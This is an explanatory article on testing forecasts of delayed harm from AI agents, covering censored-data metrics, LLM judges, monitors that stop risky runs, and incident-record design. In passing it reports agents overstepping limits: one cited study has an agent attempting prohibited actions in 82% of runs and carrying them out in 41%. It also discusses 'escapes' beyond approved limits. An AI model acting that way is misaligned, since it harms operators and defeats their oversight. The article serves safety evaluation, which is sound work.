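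## Testing forecasts before most outcomes are known

A developer who waits for every outcome may still be testing a forecaster after retiring the agent it covers. The test therefore has to use unfinished cases, and a fair comparison scores the survival head and the prompted judge on the same ones. Suppose six runs of an agent gave these results:

| Run | What is known | Head's 30-day risk | Judge's 30-day risk |
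|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm on day 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | No harm by day 15, when the customer left | 20% | 85% |
| 3 | Harm on day 20 | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | No harm by day 60 | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | No harm by day 60 | 10% | 70% |
| 6 | No harm by day 60 | 10% | 60% |

### Perfect ranking with wrong probabilities

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the run with the earlier harm received the higher risk. Run 1 forms a comparable pair with each of the other five, since all of them lasted beyond day 10. Run 3 forms pairs with runs 4, 5 and 6, but not with run 2, which was last observed before day 20. The judge orders all eight pairs correctly and scores 1. The head gives run 4 a higher risk than run 3 but orders the other seven pairs correctly, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875.

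The result depends on when observation stops. If the developer had collected the data on day 15, only the five pairs with run 1 would count, and the head would also score 1 with the same forecasts. *Let the Experts Speak* (2025) treats the ordinary C-index as a good estimate when censoring is below about 40%, but says it may be biased above that. Censoring in data on agent harm will usually be far higher. Uno's version of the C-index corrects for this bias by weighting the pairs, provided the weights are right. Software packages also differ in how they treat ties and censored pairs, so *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) recommends using the same implementation for every model in a comparison.

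The *Brier score* tests the probabilities. For censored data, it becomes

weighted Brier score at day t = (1/n) × sum of weight × (outcome − predicted risk)²

The outcome is 1 if harm occurs by day t and 0 otherwise. It becomes known when the harm occurs or, if there is none, on day t. A run observed until then gets a weight of 1/G, where G is the estimated probability that observation lasts that long. A run whose observation ends earlier gets a weight of zero.

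In the example, one of the five runs under observation on day 15 dropped out that day, so G falls from 1 to 4/5. Run 1 has a weight of 1, run 2 has 0, and the other four have 1/0.8 = 1.25 each. The weights still add up to six because the extra weight on runs 3 to 6 replaces run 2's. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that, with the correct G, the weighted score has the same expected value as the score without censoring.

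At 30 days, the head scores 0.166 and the judge 0.313, where lower is better. Giving every run the same 37.5% risk, the Kaplan–Meier estimate from these six runs, would score 0.234. The judge's probabilities therefore score worse than a constant forecast, even though they rank the runs perfectly.

*D-calibration* tests the whole survival curve. For each harmful run, the developer looks up the predicted probability of surviving to the day of the harm. If the curves are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A censored run's value is unknown but lies below its predicted survival probability at the last observation, so the test spreads that run evenly between 0 and that probability.

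Suppose both forecasters assume a constant daily risk. The head then gives run 1 a 74% chance of surviving to day 10, which falls in the upper half of the scale. Across all six runs, the head's counts are 3.2 in the upper half and 2.8 in the lower half, close to the expected three each. The judge gives run 1 only a 37% chance, and all six of the judge's values fall in the lower half. Six runs are too few for a formal test, but the judge's error is clearly toward overestimating risk.

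The same contrast occurs with real data. On the head and neck cancer patients, Miccinilli and Di Piazza found C-indices of 0.702 for their own model and 0.695 for the closest competing model. Their model passed the D-calibration test in all five test folds, and the competing model passed in one.

D-calibration is a weak test when harm is rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs cause harm and a forecaster gives every run a 1% risk, the forecast is ten times too high. It would still pass a D-calibration test with ten intervals, with a p-value of about 0.6, because nearly all the runs are censored and the test by design spreads censored runs almost evenly across the intervals. Comparing the 100 expected harms with the 10 observed ones reveals the error.

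In *Position* (2025), Lillelund, Qi and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers and judged that about 72% used measures that did not match their stated aims or did not justify their censoring assumptions. Most relied on the C-index. *The C-index illusion* (2026) describes the same habit outside medicine.

### Why resolved cases are not enough

Scoring only the cases in which harm has already happened can favor a forecaster who predicts harm too early. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated failure times for 10,000 products and stopped after four months, when about 21% had failed. They compared two forecasters who had the same information, one of whom systematically predicted failures too early. When only the failed products were scored, that forecaster had the better average score, 0.237 against 0.315 for the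 correct forecaster (lower is better).

The forecasters' order was right again when the score included the surviving products up to a fixed horizon. This score is the area under the curve of Brier scores from day zero to the horizon. The choice of horizon still matters, since two of the other forecasters swapped places between the 6-month and 12-month horizons.

Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind can properly rank forecasts of the *average* time to an event, so a developer should not ask a judge how long harm will take on average. These scores can rank forecasts of probabilities and quantiles, such as the day by which there is a 10% chance of harm.

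### Making the judge comparable

The developer can instead ask the judge for cumulative probabilities at fixed horizons, such as 7, 30 and 90 days. The question should use the same definition of harm as the survival data and specify whether reversing the action counts as an ending. The judge and the head should receive the same part of the transcript.

A judge's answers for different periods may be inconsistent. Suppose the judge gives a 20% risk of harm within 7 days, 15% within 30 days and 40% within 90 days. Cumulative risk can't fall over time, so the developer can average the first two, which gives 17.5%, 17.5% and 40%. Ideally, the developer chooses this rule before seeing any results.

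The next step is to recalibrate the judge on past outcomes. The earlier correction with monthly baselines is one way to do this. *Platt scaling* is simpler and needs only two numbers:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Using the same a and the same positive b at every horizon keeps the probabilities rising with time. In the six-run example, setting b to 1 and a to −2.1 changes the judge's risks to 70%, 41%, 52%, 33%, 22% and 16%. The order stays the same, so the C-index is still 1, but the weighted Brier score falls from 0.313 to 0.100, which is better than the head's score.

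That comparison favors the recalibrated judge over the head because the −2.1 came from the same six outcomes used to compute the score. In a real test, the developer has to fit a and b on earlier runs. Recalibration uses labels, so the judge is no longer a zero-shot forecaster, and the report should state how many harms were used. The same applies if the prompt mentions past harm rates. The report should also include the raw judge's results, which show what a developer would get on the first day of a deployment.

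### Scoring every step of a run

A forecaster that updates its estimate after each step produces a series of probabilities. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose scoring the whole series with the *Trajectory Proper Score*:

score = w₁ × S(F₁, Y) + w₂ × S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T × S(F_T, Y)

F is the forecast probability of eventual success at each step, Y is the actual outcome, and S is a score such as the Brier score or the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The weights, w, are positive and add up to 1. By default, earlier steps get more weight. For example, the weights in a four-step run are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted score is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability at every step.

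Raghu and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B for its confidence after each step of 201 customer-service tasks. Most answers were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Platt scaling changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67. The score was 5.66 worse than that of always forecasting the average success rate before scaling, and 0.008 better afterwards. The model's confidence therefore contained almost no useful information beyond that average.

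The method also applies to some unfinished runs. On a shopping benchmark, 145 of the 308 runs in the analysis reached the step limit before their outcome was known, and these were about three times as long as the completed runs. Calculating the exact score requires the probability that each unfinished run would have succeeded. A simpler version counts them all as failures. For delayed harm, the equivalent shortcut would count every unresolved run as harmless, repeating the yes/no labelling error.

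The score also requires that runs stop for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a fixed step limit. Raghu and colleagues excluded another 192 runs that ended because the agent wrote malformed output, since malformed output may be related to failure. They note that a monitor that stops suspicious runs also violates this assumption.

### When the monitor removes the risky cases

Stopping suspicious runs can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are suspicious and each has a 20% chance of causing harm, while the other 900 each have a 1% chance. Without intervention, we would expect 20 + 9 = 29 harms, or 2.9%. If a monitor stops 80 of the suspicious runs before they cause harm, we would expect 4 + 9 = 13 harms from the remaining 920, or 1.4%. Treating the stopped runs as ordinary censored cases therefore gives an estimate of about half the risk without intervention.

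Weighting can correct this error if the monitor leaves a random fifth of suspicious runs alone. Each of those 20 runs then counts five times, which gives 4 × 5 + 9 = 29 harms again. The estimate is less precise because four harms now stand for 20. If the monitor stops every suspicious run, weighting can't help because none are left to represent the stopped runs. Standard software often uses the same censoring probability for every run at a given time, which would not correct the error even if a random fifth were left alone. The developer has to let the weights depend on how suspicious each run looked.

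Measures of accuracy also become less reliable. Lillelund and colleagues simulated data in which an unrecorded link made high-risk cases more or less likely to leave observation, depending on the time of the event. As the link strengthened, the model's true C-index fell from 0.634 to 0.609, but measures computed from the censored data moved away from the true values and could indicate that the model had improved. *Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring* (2023) reports a similar drift in both the C-index and the Brier score.

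The developer can still calculate bounds without making assumptions about the missing outcomes. In the example, the stopped runs might all have been harmless or all harmful, so the risk lies between 13/1,000 and 93/1,000, or 1.3% and 9.3%. More data doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) applies the same idea to the Brier score averaged over time. For each censored case, the method finds the event times that would give the forecast its best and worst scores. In one simulation with a true score of 0.153, the bounds were 0.135 and 0.209 with 30% censoring, and 0.122 and 0.258 with 50%.

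Comparing two models is easier, because each unknown outcome has to be the same for both. Even so, Komiyama and Matsuda could confirm the usual ranking of models in only one of three real datasets. In that dataset, on mortgage repayments, 0.4% of cases were censored before the horizon, compared with 22.4% and 56.3% in the other two.

For rare harm, the bounds on a single model's score are nearly useless unless follow-up is almost complete. In a sample of n runs, each censored run with a predicted risk near zero widens the bounds at a given day by almost 1/n. If 1% of runs are censored by that day, the bounds are about 0.01 wide. When one run in 1,000 causes harm, always forecasting the average rate scores about 0.001, so the bounds are about ten times as wide as that score.

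### When warnings work

An accurate forecast can look wrong if people act on the warning and prevent the harm. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 runs a 20% risk of harm, people act on every warning, and only eight runs cause harm. The observed rate is 4%, so the forecast appears five times too high, although it may have been accurate about what would have happened without the warnings.

Acting on a random half of the warnings separates the forecast's accuracy from the effect of intervening. If 19 of the 100 warnings not acted on lead to harm, compared with four of the 100 acted on, then a forecast of about 20% was about right and the intervention prevented most of the harm. This test is acceptable only when the possible harm is mild and reversible, which rules it out for an agent that might destroy a hospital's records.

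Accurate forecasts are also weak evidence that intervening will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict task failure and used it to interrupt agents. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks absent from its training data, although that figure compares different tasks, so it may partly reflect their difficulty. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again or added a warning.

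On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while an agent based on GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70%. A third agent succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the trained predictor triggered them, and 49% when they came at the same rate but at random moments. Interrupting the agent evidently caused most of the drop in success, and nearly all of that effect came from interruptions at the first two steps.

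Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off as

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. In a 50-task pilot with household tasks, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%. The formula gives 0.107 − 0.062, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

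A pilot like this needs only 50 tasks, but its estimates are rough. At an 11% success rate, 50 tasks contain only five or six successes from which to estimate d. All these results concern task failure, so a developer would also have to weigh spoiled tasks against prevented harm. The pilot can't measure how well rare harm is prevented, because 50 tasks will probably contain none.

### Harm that nobody looks for

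Auditing flagged runs more often than unflagged ones can greatly exaggerate the share of harms a forecaster catches. Suppose a forecaster flags 500 of 10,000 runs. Auditors check all 500 and find 25 harms, then check a random 5% of the other 9,500 runs and find two more. The forecaster flagged 25 of the 27 harms found, or 93%. But auditors checked only one in 20 unflagged runs, so the two harms found there represent an estimated 40. That brings the estimated total to 65 harms, of which the forecaster flagged about 38%.

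Two observed harms are compatible with a total of about 5 to 144 in the unflagged runs, so the true share caught could be anywhere from 15% to 84%. For estimating the total, the 27 harms are about as informative as five equally weighted ones. The only real way to narrow the range is to check more of the unflagged runs.

### When the agent changes

A new model version can behave differently in situations where the old one was safe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that, in theory, even complete data on an AI system's decisions can leave its choices in a new situation undetermined. In the paper's example, a system chooses treatments and has learned their effects correctly. Observers have complete data on its decisions and the results, and want to know what it would choose for patients if a second drug held their blood pressure fixed.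 Two different internal models of the world fit all the data but favour opposite treatments for these patients.

The result means that more transcripts from the old setting won't always help. Forecasting can still be useful, because in other cases past behaviour is enough to rule out some decisions. Testing on later periods and versions, as suggested earlier, is still the practical remedy, but outcomes lag behind releases. If harm takes up to 90 days to appear and a new version arrives every 60, the developer will always be testing forecasts for a version that has already been replaced.

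A survival model can sometimes still rank cases well in a new setting. Mesinovic and Zhu reported a C-index of 0.812 for a transformer moved between two intensive-care databases. However, patients in different hospitals probably resemble each other more than successive AI models do.

### What incident records would have to contain

All these corrections depend on records that developers rarely publish. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents. It studied *escapes*, which are effects outside the limits the operator had approved, whether or not they cause harm. Each attempt by an agent can end in approved completion, a safe stop or an escape, or the run can continue. A monitor adds a fourth ending only if it stops runs.

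Bouke splits the hazard of escape into two parts:

hazard of escape = chance of an out-of-scope attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

The second factor depends largely on the environment. In one study that the paper cites, an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment blocked about half. A survival model trained only on successful attempts would underestimate the risk in an environment with weaker barriers.

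No evaluation published everything needed to estimate these hazards. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 79 did not distinguish running out of steps or time from failure. Nine of the incident reports did not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Two readers agreed on that question in only 55% of cases, mostly because the reports were vague.

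The paper proposes a record for each attempt. The first five rows below adapt its main fields, and the last adds what delayed harm requires:

| Field | Why a forecaster needs it |
|---|---|
| Task, model version and any runs that share them | To split the data and avoid counting related runs as independent |
| Attempt number, step limit, and whether the agent knew the limit | To measure time at risk |
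| How the run ended, with running out of steps recorded separately | To distinguish censoring from competing events |
| Out-of-scope attempts, including blocked ones | To separate the agent's behaviour from the environment's barriers |
| Attempts to stop, and any action by a monitor | To identify runs whose ending depended on their risk |
| Dates of the harm, its discovery and the last check, and the reason for each check | To date delayed harm and correct for unequal scrutiny |

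The field for attempts to stop is useful because the final outcome may not reveal them. In the January security incident described earlier, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, yet a record with only the final outcome would suggest that it never tried to stop.

### A study that would compare the two approaches

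The comparison could use an agent that maintains company computer systems. A run would count as harmful if, within 90 days, a person had to restore or repair something the agent changed. Researchers can check every run for this in restoration logs and support tickets, regardless of what the forecasters predict. Auditors who can't see the forecasts would also check a random 5% of runs to estimate how much harm is missing from these records.

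Suppose the agent completes 4,000 runs a month and 1% of them cause such harm:

| Runs from | Use | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| January–June | Training | 240 |
| July–August | Recalibration | 80 |
| September–November | Extra censored cases for one version of the head | Mostly unknown at the cut-off |
| December–June | Testing, with outcomes followed to the end of September | 280 |

The developer freezes every forecaster on 30 November, when the August runs have had their full 90 days. Training labels must include only what people knew by that date. A fifth of the task types appear only in the test period, which reduces the harms available for training to about 190 and for recalibration to 64. All settings learned from data, including the boundaries between time intervals, come from the training runs.

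The study would compare six forecasters:

- a table of past harm rates by task type and agent version, with the overall rate for new types
- the raw judge
- the recalibrated judge
- a yes/no classifier for harm within 90 days, trained on embeddings
- a survival head on the same embeddings
- a survival head that also receives the judge's score

Comparison with the classifier tests whether survival modelling adds anything to ordinary training on text. The extra censored runs test one of survival modelling's main supposed advantages. The judge should be a fixed model whose training data end before the test period, since later data might include some of the incidents. Training the head on random subsets of 25, 50 and 100 harms would also show roughly how many it takes for the head to outperform the judge, if it does.

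The people running the agent don't see the forecasts during the test. Existing safety rules still apply, and anyone who sees serious danger stops the run. Those stops are recorded as a separate ending, and the analysis reports both weighted results and bounds.

The main measures are the C-index and the weighted Brier score at 90 days, with expected and observed harms for each agent version. The C-index should also be reported separately for pairs of runs from the same task, for the reason Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, since runs of the same task are not independent.

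The precision of the C-index depends more on the number of harms than on the number of runs. With a C-index near 0.8 and many harmless runs, its standard error is about 0.27 divided by the square root of the number of harms. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.05 in C-index with 80% power requires about 220 harms in the test set. We expect 280, which leaves some margin for weighting and for related runs. The new task types would supply about 56 harms, enough to detect a difference of 0.10 but not much less.

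A common rule of thumb is to train on about ten events, here harms, per weight. A head with three wide time intervals and embeddings compressed to 16 numbers has 19 weights, so training it requires about 190 harms. The whole study therefore needs roughly 530 harms from 60,000 fully followed runs. If only one run in 1,000 caused harm, the study would need ten times as many runs.
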